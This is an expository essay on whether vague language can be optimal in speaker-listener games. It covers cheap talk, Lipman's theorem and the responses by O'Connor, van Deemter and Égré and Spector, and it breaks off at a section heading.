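# Whether vague language can be optimal between parties with conflicting interests

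## What would it mean for vague language to be optimal?

Philosophers and linguists who study vague language mostly want to know what vague words mean, while game theorists ask whether anybody gains from speaking vaguely. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and game theorists treat speech as one such choice. One person knows something, another has to act, and the first decides how much to say and in what words.

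In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, the philosopher Scott Soames (2010) describes signing up for insurance at his job. A benefits officer wanted to know whether he had children young enough for the policy to cover, and he said that he had two, both over 21. "That's too vague," the officer told him. Some children stay eligible until they turn 26, so the officer needed to know exactly how old his were. Soames presumably knew their ages and could easily have given them.

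Some speakers have reason to be cagey. Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, mention legal statutes, an invitation to come up for coffee, and Alan Greenspan, who said that since becoming a central banker he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence". When a speaker like Greenspan could be more precise, can a less precise message be better, and for whom? Answering this requires a model of the conversation and some care with the words "vague" and "optimal", which different authors use for quite different things.

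### The speaker-listener game

The standard model reduces a conversation to a single message. The speaker learns the state, a fact the listener does not know, such as a person's height, and then chooses a message. The listener hears the message and chooses an action. Each party gets a payoff, a number for how much that party likes the result. The payoffs depend only on the state and the action.

Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk because the messages have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that talk still changes payoffs indirectly, because people respond to it. If the two parties want similar things, a misinformed listener will act in ways that hurt the speaker too, and this can be enough to keep the speaker honest.

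In their example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. The two states are high and low ability, and only Sally knows which is hers. The demanding job suits high ability, and the other suits low ability, because an able person would get bored in it. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
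| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Rayco starts with 50-50 beliefs about her ability. Given those beliefs, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to the company on average and the undemanding job is worth 1.5, so without more information it would offer her the undemanding job.

A strategy is a complete plan. Sally's specifies what she says at each level of ability, and Rayco's specifies which job it offers after each message. Suppose Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. She gets 2 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low, and in either case a lie would get her 0. Rayco cannot do better than to give her the job that suits her. These strategies, together with matching beliefs, form an equilibrium, which means that neither party can gain by changing strategy alone. The particular words are arbitrary. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut"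 for low, as long as Rayco understood the code.

The same game has a much worse equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores whatever Sally says and offers her the undemanding job. Sally then has no reason to make what she says depend on her ability, and if it doesn't, Rayco is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this babbling, and every cheap talk game has such an equilibrium, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd in Sally's case, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a word and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right as a description of people, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't exclude babbling, so it stays in the model as the baseline for measuring everything else.

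In both equilibria Sally can use a pure strategy, which fixes one message for each state. A mixed strategy chooses among several messages at random. For example, Sally might always claim high ability when she has it, and claim it half the time when she does not. By Bayes' rule, Rayco should then believe that the probability of high ability, given the claim, is the probability that she has high ability and claims it, divided by the total probability that she claims it.

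P(high, given the claim) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Rayco's belief has moved from 1/2 to 2/3. The demanding job is now worth 2/3 to the company and the undemanding job 1, so Rayco still offers the undemanding job. If low-ability Sally makes the false claim only a quarter of the time, the belief rises to 4/5, the demanding job is worth 0.8 against 0.6, and Rayco offers the demanding job instead. But these last strategies are not an equilibrium, because low-ability Sally gets 0 when she makes the false claim and 1 when she tells the truth, so she would stop making the false claim.

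### Four things that people call vague

Soames's "over 21" is a coarse message that covers many ages but has a sharp boundary. Most people would call it vague, but Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, would not. Lipman's example is "above six feet", which is less informative than "6 foot 2" but still picks out a definite set of people. De Jaegher and van Rooij, in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts*, call such messages general. A coarse message need not cover neighboring states. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "two or four or six", which leaves the number uncertain but is true under exact conditions. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the starting point for most work on speakers whose interests differ from their listeners', uses coarse messages in which the speaker reports only which of several intervals contains the state.

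An expression is ambiguous when it has several separate meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and neither meaning needs to be vague. Everyday usage of "ambiguity" is also loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) cites the US policy of "strategic ambiguity" toward Taiwan, which mostly leaves something unspecified, much as "one of my sisters" does when the speaker has three. Ambiguity has a small part in the game-theory literature. De Jaegher and van Rooij imagine Juliet, in love with Romeo, ironically calling him a "Dreadful guy!" and risking that he misses the irony. They offer this as a possible reading of the models with unreliable messages, but concede that it is a case of ambiguity more than of vagueness.

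Philosophers usually use "vagueness" to mean the existence of borderline cases. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, illustrates them with the word "tall", applied only to the male undergraduates of one university to keep the context fixed. A student of 200 cm is tall, and if a student of some height is tall, then surely a student 0.1 cm shorter is tall too. Applying the second claim once implies that a student of 199.9 cm is tall, but applying it a thousand times implies that a student of 100 cm is tall, which is absurd. This is the sorites paradox. Mahtani contrasts "tall" with a basketball team's minimum height, which a person may not know but could look up. With "tall" there seems to be nothing to look up, although philosophers called epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists and that we cannot know where it lies.

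Borderline cases are hard to represent in a game because a pure strategy always gives each message a sharp meaning. Lipman therefore models vagueness as a mixed strategy. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) illustrates this with two words and three heights, 180, 185 and 190 cm. A speaker who always calls the first two "short" and the third "tall" has a precise language, which becomes vague if she instead calls 185 "short" half the time and "tall" half the time, so that the two words overlap. If the three heights are equally likely, a listener who hears "tall" from the vague speaker should put 2/3 on 190 and 1/3 on 185. Lipman's theorem is that vagueness in this sense never beats precision when the two parties want the same thing.

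Égré and Spector do not accept that the overlap amounts to vagueness. A speaker who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half is using a mixed strategy, yet both words have exact definitions and a square is a clear case of each. They hold that a vague word has an open parameter in its meaning, so "tall" means "taller than t", with t left unsettled. Lipman replies that he doubts whether words mean anything apart from how people use them, so for him vagueness can only lie in how people use words in a particular equilibrium. He also says that he never meant mixed strategies to be the right definition, only one that fits in some respects. The square example does seem to rule out mixed strategies as a definition of vagueness. It is a weaker objection to them as a description of what the listener faces, because under either account the chance of hearing "tall" rises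 with height and the listener can't infer a cutoff from the word.

In a noisy language, what the listener understands can differ from what the speaker meant. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) assume that, with some fixed probability, the listener receives a random message instead of the one the speaker sent and cannot tell that this has happened. In the later model by Blume and Board, the message is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener's interpretation follows a bell curve around it, usually close to what the speaker meant but occasionally far off. The speaker therefore knows only the probability of each response to a message, whereas a speaker in the Crawford-Sobel model knows exactly how the listener will respond. Blume and Board distinguish this noise from intentional vagueness, in which the speaker chooses a less precise message than the listener would want, even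 though a more precise one is available.

A proof that noise helps does not yet show that vague words like "tall" or "probably" help, because it is doubtful how well noise represents such words. Blume and colleagues list three ways for talk to go wrong: the speaker picks the wrong words, the listener mishears them, or the listener misunderstands them. Only the last has much to do with vagueness. De Jaegher and van Rooij find it very hard to link the noise models to natural language, and note that one of the original examples was a carrier pigeon that sometimes fails to arrive.

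### Bias and squared loss

Sally had nothing to gain from lying. Farrell and Rabin then change one number, raising low-ability Sally's payoff in the demanding job from 0 to 2, perhaps because the job pays better. Now Sally wants Rayco to think she has high ability whether or not she does, so Rayco has no reason to believe her when she says so.

The interesting cases are those where the parties' interests only partly conflict. Sally wants Rayco to overrate her ability a little, so that she is paid more, but not so much that she gets a job she cannot handle. If her true ability is a number t, she would most like Rayco to believe it is t + b, where b is her bias. Both parties know b, so Rayco is uncertain only about her ability.

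In the usual mathematical version the state t lies somewhere between 0 and 1, every value equally likely, and the action a is a number too. The listener's ideal action is t and the speaker's is t + b. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that party wanted:

listener's loss = (a − t)²

speaker's loss = (a − t − b)²

With t = 0.4, b = 0.1 and a = 0.6, the listener loses 0.04 and the speaker 0.01. Because the losses are squared, missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1, so both parties dislike gambles. Squaring also makes the listener's best action the average of the states that the message leaves possible, weighted by their probabilities.

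Under babbling, the listener learns nothing and chooses 0.5, so the listener's expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.083. The speaker's miss is the listener's miss shifted by b. Because the listener's misses average zero, the cross term vanishes when the speaker's miss is squared and averaged, so the speaker's expected loss is the listener's plus b². With a bias of 0.1, that is about 0.093. If the listener knew the state exactly, the listener would lose nothing and the speaker would lose b², here 0.01. Crawford and Sobel proved this relation between the two losses, and *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses it. The relation holds in any equilibrium where the listener is free to choose the best action given what the message revealed.

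### Better for whom, and better than what

The speaker's and listener's expected losses always differ by b², so any change of equilibrium that helps the listener on average helps the speaker by the same amount. This need not hold in games with other payoffs.

"On average" means as judged before the speaker learns the state. For example, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who learns that the state is 0.4 wants the action 0.5, which is exactly what a listener who ignores all messages will choose. Babbling therefore gives the speaker no loss in that state, while a listener who knew the truth would choose 0.4 and give the speaker a loss of 0.01. So a speaker may favor an informative language in advance and regret it after learning the state. Goltsman and colleagues use the average in advance partly because a speaker who picked the rules after seeing the state might reveal it by the choice.

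A claim that vague language is optimal also needs a comparison. Babbling is a weak one. Lipman's is stricter because it compares vague and precise uses of the same vocabulary. With a word for every height, the speaker could simply state the height, and vagueness would have no advantage. He therefore takes the interesting case to be a language with fewer words than heights, and asks why "tall" should not just mean, say, above 6 foot 2.

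When interests conflict, one can compare a language with the best equilibrium of direct talk or with the best outcome an outsider could arrange. Goltsman and colleagues consider two kinds of outsider. A mediator hears the speaker's report and recommends an action, which the listener may refuse. An arbitrator hears the report and announces an action that the listener must take, because both parties have agreed to this arrangement and a court will enforce it. A mediator can reproduce whatever direct talk achieves, and an arbitrator can reproduce whatever a mediator achieves, so each standard is at least as demanding as the one before.

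An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off, including outcomes the two could not reach by talking. A language can therefore be the best equilibrium available to two people who do not trust each other and still be inefficient. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) applies this test to cheap talk in which the speaker or the listener randomizes.

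## Why does vagueness have no value when speaker and listener want the same thing?

Lipman wrote the first version of *Why is Language Vague?* in the summer of 1999 and has revised it several times since without changing the argument. The whole abstract of the February 2025 version is "I don't know." He asks why people put up with a word like "tall" when they could agree on a cutoff for it. He looked for something they would lose by agreeing on one and found nothing in the standard models of game theory.

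### One payoff for both parties

Lipman changes the speaker-listener game only by giving both parties the same payoff, u(h, a), which depends on the state h and the action a. This rules out conflict of interest by assumption. He thinks it clear that a speaker who wants something different from the listener may be vague to hide information, but he doubts that this is the main reason language is vague. O'Connor (2013) similarly says in *The Evolution of Vagueness* that people are often vague when they have little or no conflict with their listeners.

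Lipman allows for fewer words than states, since with a word for every state there would be hardly anything to prove. He also finds a word for every state unrealistic for heights, which vary continuously, while the number of words anyone could utter in less than a century is finite. Small vocabularies also matter because economists can easily explain them by modeling people with limited memory or attention. If a small vocabulary made vagueness worthwhile, the puzzle would be solved. He therefore puts no limit on the size of the vocabulary and treats small ones as the real test.

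A small vocabulary makes a language coarse but not vague. A language is vague in Lipman's sense only if the speaker uses a mixed strategy, calling the same height "tall" on some occasions and "short" on others.

### Theorem 1

The vague speaker from the earlier example has two words for three equally likely heights. She calls 180 cm "short" and 190 cm "tall", and tosses a coin to choose the word for 185 cm. The listener guesses the height, and both parties lose the square of the error. The best guess is 188.3 cm after "tall" and 181.7 cm after "short", which gives an expected loss of 5.56. This is an equilibrium because both guesses are equally far from 185 cm, so the speaker has no reason to prefer either word for that height.

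If the speaker always calls 185 "short" instead of flipping a coin, and the listener keeps the same two guesses, the loss stays at 5.56 because the two words were equally good for 185. But the listener can now improve the guesses. "Tall" always means 190 and "short" means 180 or 185, so the best guesses are 190 and 182.5, which reduce the loss to 4.17.

Lipman's theorem generalizes this. Let V(σ₁, σ₂) be the expected payoff when the speaker uses strategy σ₁ and the listener uses σ₂, where either strategy may be mixed. Suppose some pair of strategies achieves the highest possible expected payoff, and call that payoff V*.

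1. This best pair is an equilibrium. A party who departs from it alone can only change V, and V cannot go above V*.
2. The speaker's mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies, so V* is a weighted average of what those pure strategies earn against the listener's strategy. None of them can earn more than V*. If one earned less, the average would fall below V*. So each of them earns exactly V*.
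3. Fix any one of those pure strategies for the speaker. The same reasoning, applied to the listener, shows that every pure strategy in the listener's mixture also earns exactly V* against it.
4. The resulting pair of pure strategies therefore earns V*, and like the pair in step 1 it is an equilibrium.

Since the speaker's strategy is now pure, her language is precise, and it does as well as the best vague language could. Lipman adds that vagueness will be strictly worse "except in unusual cases". These cases are ties, where two words do equally well at a particular height and the speaker can toss a coin between them without gaining or losing anything. Even when no pair of strategies reaches V* exactly, averaging shows that for every mixed pair, some pure pair does at least as well.

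Lipman calls the proof "almost trivial" and says the result goes little further than a corollary Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley published in 1996. The proof relies entirely on the shared payoff, and it fails at step 1 if the speaker and listener have separate payoffs.

The boundary stays sharp even when near misses earn some payoff, as they usually do in conversations about height. O'Connor studies games in which the payoff declines gradually as the listener's action gets further from the right one. When all states are equally likely, the best equilibria divide the range into blocks of neighboring states, as equal in size as possible, and the listener acts as if the state were in the middle of the block. Correia and Franke, in *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, plot the best language for fifty states and two words, in which the speaker switches from one word to the other at a single point.

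### Theorem 2

A speaker who never randomizes can still leave the listener unsure about what matters. Lipman gives an abstract example, which can be illustrated with hotel beds. A guest is 180, 185 or 190 cm tall, with equal probability, and the listener must choose a bed. Only a guest of 190 cm needs the long bed, so 180 and 185 call for the same choice. Suppose the speaker uses one word for 180 and 190 and another for 185. Both words have sharp meanings, but when the listener hears the first, the probability that the standard bed will do falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Overall, the listener picks the right bed two times out of three, which is no better than ignoring the speaker and always choosing the standard bed.

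Under Lipman's second definition, a language is precise only if the speaker uses a pure strategy and gives equivalent states the same word. By Theorem 2, if any pair of strategies reaches V*, then some equilibrium with a language precise in this stricter sense also reaches it.

The proof starts from the pure equilibrium that Theorem 1 provides. Suppose the speaker uses different words for 180 and 185 in this equilibrium. Because the listener's actions have the same ranking in both states, the speaker would already be using one word for both heights if it led to a better action than the other. So the two words must lead to equally good actions, and she can use one of them for both heights without changing the payoff. After she does the same for every group of equivalent states, the payoff is still V*, and neither party can improve on it.

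Égré and Spector object that a message that doesn't settle the listener's question is irrelevant, which is different from being vague. The hotel example supports their objection, since neither word in it has a borderline case. Theorem 2 adds little to Theorem 1 as an argument about "tall".

### Fetching Mr. X from the airport

In Lipman's example, the speaker describes Mr. X to the listener, who must pick him up at the airport, where two other people are also waiting. The three people's heights are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where 0 is the shortest possible person and 1 the tallest. The listener can't measure anyone but can see who is taller than whom, and may approach only one person. If that person is Mr. X, both parties get a payoff of 1. Otherwise both get 0. With no description, they succeed one time in three.

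The speaker has two words, "short" and "tall", and the listener approaches the shortest person on hearing "short" and the tallest on hearing "tall". If Mr. X has height h, each of the others is shorter with probability h. He is therefore the tallest of the three with probability h² and the shortest with probability (1 − h)². The speaker should say "tall" when h is above 1/2, the median height, because h² is then the larger probability.

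The listener has no reason to respond differently. Given that h is above 1/2, Mr. X is the tallest with probability 7/12, the middle one with probability 4/12 and the shortest with probability 1/12. The case of "short" is the mirror image, so the chance of success is twice the contribution from the upper half of the heights:

P(success) = 2 × ∫ h² dh, from h = 1/2 to h = 1

= 2 × (1/3 − 1/24) = 7/12 ≈ 0.583

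Lipman shows that this is the only equilibrium in which the listener never randomizes, apart from babbling, where the words carry no information. By Theorem 1, it is therefore the best possible language with two words. The cutoff stays at the median regardless of the number of people at the airport or the distribution of their heights. With nine other people instead of two, the listener picks the right person about 20% of the time using this language, compared with 10% without a description.

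He compares this with a mixed equilibrium. The speaker uses one word for middle heights, between about 0.21 and 0.79, and another for both extremes. The listener approaches the person of middle height after hearing the first word, and tosses a coin to choose between the tallest and the shortest after hearing the second. They succeed with probability 0.43.

This is a strange illustration of vagueness, because the speaker's words have exact boundaries and only the listener randomizes. A fairer comparison would use a speaker who says "tall" with probability h, so that a man at 0.9 is called tall nine times out of ten and a man at 0.5 half the time. The listener should still approach the tallest person on hearing "tall". The chance of success is then the average of h × h² + (1 − h) × (1 − h)² over h, which is 1/2.

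| How the speaker describes Mr. X | Chance of finding him |
|---|---|
| No description | 0.333 |
| One word for middling heights, one for both extremes | 0.43 |
| "Tall" with a probability that rises steadily with height | 0.5 |
| "Tall" above the median, "short" below it | 0.583 |

So a gradual "tall" does help the listener a good deal. It just helps less than a sharp one.

### The usual defenses of vague words

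Lipman considers the likely objections to this result. Perhaps the most obvious is that nobody can see a height exactly, so a speaker with a sharp cutoff would often not know which side of it a person fell on. Lipman replies by letting h stand for the speaker's impression of the height instead of the height itself. The theorem still applies, and the best language now draws a sharp line between impressions. For example, the speaker might say "tall" whenever she thinks the person is more likely than not to be above 6 foot 2. Lipman agrees that people don't carry such exact probabilities in their heads. But the usual way to model this, which is to give the speaker a set of probabilities instead of a single one, doesn't change the result, because the best language would then sort those sets sharply.

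This saves the theorem but concedes quite a lot. Suppose a speaker follows the sharp rule but sometimes misjudges height by an inch or two. She will judge a man of exactly 6 foot 2 to be tall about half the time, and a man of 6 foot 3 more often. The listener then hears a word whose chance of use rises with height, which is what Lipman wanted mixed strategies to represent. Poor eyesight could therefore explain why "tall" has a blurred edge, although a speaker with better eyesight would still communicate better. *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games* (Franke and Correia, 2016) develops a similar explanation, in which vagueness is a by-product of the limits on how people process information.

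Vague words are also quick to say, and they often carry a judgment. In *What Game Theory can do for NLG* (natural language generation, or software that turns data into text), van Deemter (2009) finds that these advantages justify giving less information or adding an evaluation, neither of which requires vagueness. For example, a doctor who reads 39.82 degrees on a thermometer may tell the patient "you have a high fever", which leaves out the decimals and warns that the reading is worrying. "Forty degrees" would save effort too, and it has no borderline cases. A precisely defined word can also carry a warning, as "obese" does when doctors define it as a body mass index above 30.

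What counts as tall depends on the comparison group, and a vague word seems to adapt to this more easily than a precise one. Lipman would let the cutoff change with the context, to 15 inches for a newborn and 6 foot 10 for a professional basketball player. The theorem then holds within each context if both parties know which context they are in. They sometimes don't, as when a speaker is comparing a man with his brothers while the listener is thinking of men in general. Context can also make ambiguity useful. According to O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, Carlos Santana has shown that ambiguous signals outperform precise ones when signals are costly and the listener can observe cues from the context. This supports reusing words for different meanings, but it doesn't give borderline cases any value.

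A separate cutoff for every context would be a lot to remember. Lipman answers that what matters is whether the cutoffs are harder to remember than a vague meaning, and nobody has a model that could settle this. Economists have models that penalize complicated strategies. People in such a model might well use fewer words, but the theorem holds for a vocabulary of any size. I do not think this refutes the objection about memory, and Lipman does not treat it as a refutation, since he thinks people obviously find it easier to talk when they are allowed to be vague.

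A better defense of vagueness, which Lipman takes from the philosopher Mark Sainsbury, is that people learn a concept from its central cases outward. Somebody who joins a community with an agreed cutoff for "tall" never observes the cutoff, only the people on either side of it. After a while the newcomer knows that 5 foot 5 is short and 6 foot 6 is tall, but remains unsure about the heights in between. Lipman grants that people may learn "nice" or "red" this way, but he says the newcomer could look up the cutoff for "tall" in a dictionary and measure people.

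Few people learn words that way, and O'Connor's simulations suggest that they would do worse if they tried to learn every boundary exactly. Her speakers and listeners begin by choosing at random and become more likely to repeat whatever has worked. Some of them also generalize. For example, a speaker who succeeds with "tall" at 185 cm becomes more likely to use it at 184 and 186 too. Near a boundary, each success with one word also makes speakers more likely to use it where they usually use the other, so the boundary never becomes sharp. In a game with 1,000 states, four words and a million rounds, the learners who generalized most widely earned 89% of the best possible payoff, compared with 41% for those who did not generalize.

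O'Connor accepts Lipman's theorem, and her results fit it. In a game with 200 states and 40 words, learners who generalized widely did best after 100,000 rounds. After 10 million rounds, those who generalized narrowly had overtaken the rest because their words were less vague. In this game, learning faster meant ending up with vaguer words. O'Connor compares only two learning rules, and acknowledges that a more sophisticated learner might be both fast and precise.

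Finally, speakers differ on where a vague word applies. Lipman represents this by letting the speaker's usage depend on a private fact that doesn't affect payoffs, such as where she grew up. The listener then can't tell exactly what she means. But they could do at least as well if she ignored that fact, so the variation in usage has no value. This shows that people would benefit from a common usage, but not how they should communicate without one.

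Van Deemter's *Vagueness Facilitates Search* takes up that problem with a story about a diamond stolen by one of the Emperor's 1,000 eunuchs. A dying witness says only that the thief is tall. If the Emperor takes "tall" to mean above average, his men search 500 eunuchs in no particular order and find the thief after about 250 searches. If the witness had a looser standard and the thief is not among the 500, they need about 750, compared with an expected 500 with no description. Suppose instead that the Emperor considers 100 eunuchs clearly tall and 400 borderline, and that the thief is equally likely to be in either group. Searching the clearly tall ones first lowers the average to 175. In *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited*, Franke similarly argues that a vague idea of a word's meaning helps each speaker adapt to differences between speakers.

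The Emperor gains by treating "tall" as vague, but only because he can't know what the witness meant by it. Suppose that every eunuch is equally likely to be the thief, and that witnesses call the 100 tallest and a quarter of the next 400 "tall". They then use the word for 200 men, and the Emperor needs 175 searches on average. If every witness used it for exactly the 200 tallest, he would need 100.

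### A fault in the models

Lipman concludes that there is "something wrong with the model, not the world", and he does not recommend that anyone give up vague words. If his theorem described real speech, every society in history would have tolerated a needless loss by using them. He finds that far-fetched, though he admits that living in a country without the metric system might undercut his argument.

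Modifying the existing kind of model has not shown that vagueness has value when players want the same thing. Correia and Franke survey several modified models, including ones where players remember only their recent conversations or make small mistakes in working out their payoffs. Vague usage does appear in these models, but when memory is limited, each player still speaks a sharp language and only the population average is vague. More generally, the players would get higher payoffs from a sharp language if their limitations allowed them to reach one. Such models can therefore explain why vagueness persists, but they don't show that it benefits anyone.

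Lipman suspects the problem is how economists represent information. In their models, learning something means learning that the state lies in a certain set. The set may be large, and the learner may be mistaken about it, but it always has definite members. He thinks explaining vagueness requires a model of vague knowledge, and says he does not know how to write one down.

Lipman suggests three possible explanations for vague language. Vague information may be easier to produce and to take in, in a way that no current model captures. Vague words may also protect people against situations they cannot foresee, as when a contract requires one party to act "with all due speed" because nobody can list in advance everything that might cause a delay. His most ambitious suggestion is that people's own view of the world is vague. The statistician Leonard Savage remarked in 1967 that you can never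 be confident of having composed the ten-word telegram that suits you best, because somebody may suggest a clear improvement that had not occurred to you. If people cannot rank even ten-word telegrams, Lipman thinks, they can hardly have an exact view of the world that they then choose to report loosely. He knows of no model that formalizes this idea.

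## Can vague words still help people who share an interest?

*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) argues that a vague answer can be the best one, even when speaker and listener want exactly the same thing. It uses a case like that of a woman whose friend asks how many people were at a party she went to. She did not count them, but she is sure there were from 40 to 100, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and puts the chance of a number between 60 and 80 at 80%.

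"Between 40 and 100" is certainly true, but it doesn't show that she favors 70. "Between 60 and 80" is more useful but has a 20% chance of being false. She could say she is 80% confident that the number is between 60 and 80, but that is long. "Around 70" is shorter, doesn't rule out 55 or 85, and still conveys that numbers near 70 are more likely than numbers far from it.

Bertrand Russell observed in 1923 that a vague belief is more likely to be true than a precise one, because more facts would make it true. Égré and colleagues agree that vague words protect speakers from error, but this can't fully explain why people use them, since "between 2 and 97" is precise and just as safe. They think "around", unlike an interval, also conveys which values the speaker considers more likely.

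### How a listener interprets "around"

In their model, "x is around n" means that x lies within some distance y of n, and the language does not fix y. The listener is therefore unsure about both x and y. Suppose the speaker says "around 20". If x is 20, the sentence is true whatever y is, but if x is 12, it is true only if y is at least 8. By Bayes' rule, the listener should shift belief toward the numbers that make the sentence true under more values of y:

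P(x = k, given "around n") is proportional to P(x = k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|)

The first factor is the probability that the listener gave to k beforehand. The second is the probability that the range meant by "around n" includes k. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the probabilities add up to 1.

After hearing "between", the listener drops every number outside the interval and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so the odds between any two numbers inside it stay the same. But "around 20" raises the odds of 20 against 25 whatever the listener believed beforehand, as long as y might be less than 5. A listener who strongly expected 25 may still think it more likely than 20, but by a smaller margin.

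Égré and colleagues give an example in which x is a whole number from 0 to 8. At first both parties think all nine numbers are equally likely, and the listener thinks y is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The speaker then learns something that makes her almost sure x is from 3 to 5. The table below shows her belief and what the listener would believe after each of two messages. All three beliefs are symmetric around 4, so numbers equally far from 4 share a column, which shows the probability of each number.

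| Number | 4 | 3 and 5, each | 2 and 6, each | 1 and 7, each | 0 and 8, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's belief | 64% | 16% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Listener, after "between 1 and 7" | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Listener, after "around 4" | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% |

To decide which message is better, they ask how surprised each party would be on learning the true number. Information theory measures surprise as minus the logarithm of the probability that a person had given to what turned out to be true. A message's score is the amount by which the speaker expects the listener's surprise to exceed her own, a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

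score = sum over k of P_speaker(k) × ln(P_speaker(k) / P_listener(k))

A score of 0 means the two beliefs match. "Between 1 and 7" scores 0.89 and "around 4" scores 0.65, so "around" is better, mostly because it leads the listener to give more probability to 4. A wider interval would score worse than "between 1 and 7", and a narrower one would score infinity because it would exclude a number the speaker thinks possible.

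The result depends a good deal on that infinite penalty. "Between 3 and 5" would be true 96% of the time, and many people would probably find it a good answer. The result also requires a listener who cares how likely each number is. A caterer deciding how many spare meals to cook, for example, needs to know how likely the outlying numbers are. If the listener only had to guess the number and lost the square of the error, the best guess would be 4 after either message, and "around" would have no advantage.

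The advantage can grow when the speaker and listener reason about each other. A speaker who thought no number more likely than the others would probably have said "between", so the listener can take "around" as a sign that she thinks one number is most likely, and she can choose her words with this in mind. Égré and colleagues simulate speakers who usually, but not always, pick the best of six messages. A speaker who thinks 4 is most likely and rules out only 0 and 8 says "around 4" 66% of the time to a listener who takes her literally, and 94% of the time after she and the listener have reasoned about each other for several rounds. If she instead thinks the numbers from 1 to 7 are equally likely, she mostly says "between 1 and 7".

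Égré and Spector extend the argument to "tall". Suppose a speaker thinks Gloria is probably about 185 cm but is far from sure. "Taller than 170 cm" might be false, and "taller than 155 cm" is safe but uninformative. "Tall" raises the listener's estimate gradually, and in their example it scores better than any interval. They suspect every vague word works better than its precise alternatives in some context, though they have not proved it.

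The model does not explain why people who know the exact figure also speak vaguely. A teacher who knows that 19 children came to class may say "around 20". A runner may tell someone who knows nothing about the steeplechase that she runs it "very fast", because "11 minutes 12 seconds" would mean nothing to them. But a precise phrase, "faster than nine runners in ten", would also help that listener.

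### Vague use of a word and use of a vague word

Égré and Spector explain why this apparent counterexample is consistent with Lipman's theorem that vagueness never beats precision between people with the same interests. The woman back from the party can follow a fixed rule of saying "around 70" whenever she has that belief. This is a pure strategy, so her language is precise by Lipman's definition. The word "around" is still vague, because nothing settles how far from 70 it reaches.

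In their view, Lipman fails to distinguish "making vague use of a word" from "making use of a vague word". In one of their examples, a speaker who calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half makes vague use of two words with exact definitions. In another, a mathematician chooses at random between writing "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x", which is also a mixed strategy, but nobody would call either formula vague.

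Lipman replied in a postscript to the 2025 version of his paper. He agrees that he does not draw their distinction, but says that none exists if meaning comes only from use. He also denies that his view makes the mathematician vague. He argues that readers who know the mathematician's habits will understand both formulas perfectly, so neither is vague in his usage. They would be vague if the mathematician were inventing a language and used "x ≤ y" for "John is tall" and "y ≥ x" for "The table is large".

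This answer works less well for the squares. The mathematician's two formulas are equally likely whenever either is true, so a reader loses nothing by not knowing which to expect. But the other speaker always says "rectangle" for an oblong and only half the time for a square. If the two shapes are equally common, a listener who hears "rectangle" should think an oblong twice as likely as a square. So "rectangle", despite its exact definition, leaves the same kind of doubt about shape that "tall" leaves about height.

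### What would a precise report of belief cost?

Lipman has a more serious worry, which doesn't depend on how anyone defines vagueness. His theorem still applies if the state is the speaker's belief instead of the number of guests, as it did for the speaker who can't see heights exactly. Both parties want the same score to be low, so the best way of sorting beliefs into sharp classes does at least as well as any use of "around" and "between".

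Égré and Spector concede that there would be no case for vague words if the speaker could spell out her whole probability distribution without effort. They leave explicit statements of probability out of the comparison because such statements are cumbersome.

The example changes considerably if the speaker can also say how confident she is. Suppose she says "I'm 96% sure it's between 3 and 5". A listener who spreads 96% evenly over those three numbers, and the other 4% evenly over the remaining six, gets a score of about 0.24, compared with 0.65 for "around 4" (lower is better). The precise sentence does much better than the vague one, so the case for "around" depends on how much extra effort the longer sentence takes.

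Length alone seems a weak reason to prefer "around", because two people could agree on an equally short word for an exact class of beliefs. But they would have to learn many such conventions, and the speaker would have to know her own belief well enough to tell which class it belonged to. The woman at the party may have no figure like 80% in her head. Égré and Spector leave open whether speakers know their own probabilities that precisely.

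Lipman, who doubts that people have such exact beliefs, agrees that his theorem would describe real conversation badly here and says "that's exactly my point". The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find it plausible that precise reports of belief take more effort than vague ones, but neither has a model of that effort, so the advantage of "around" remains an assumption. Lipman thinks that a model by Blume and Board, in which only the speaker knows which words she can use, avoids this objection.

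Experiments so far offer little support for the view that vagueness itself is helpful. Green and van Deemter (2019), in *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness*, review earlier studies and report a series of their own on vague phrases that pick out an object. They tried to separate the effect of borderline cases from the effects of other features that vague phrases tend to have, and they conclude that the benefits come from those other features. These results are only indirect evidence against "around", because picking out an object is a different task from reporting an uncertain number.

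### When two people use a word differently

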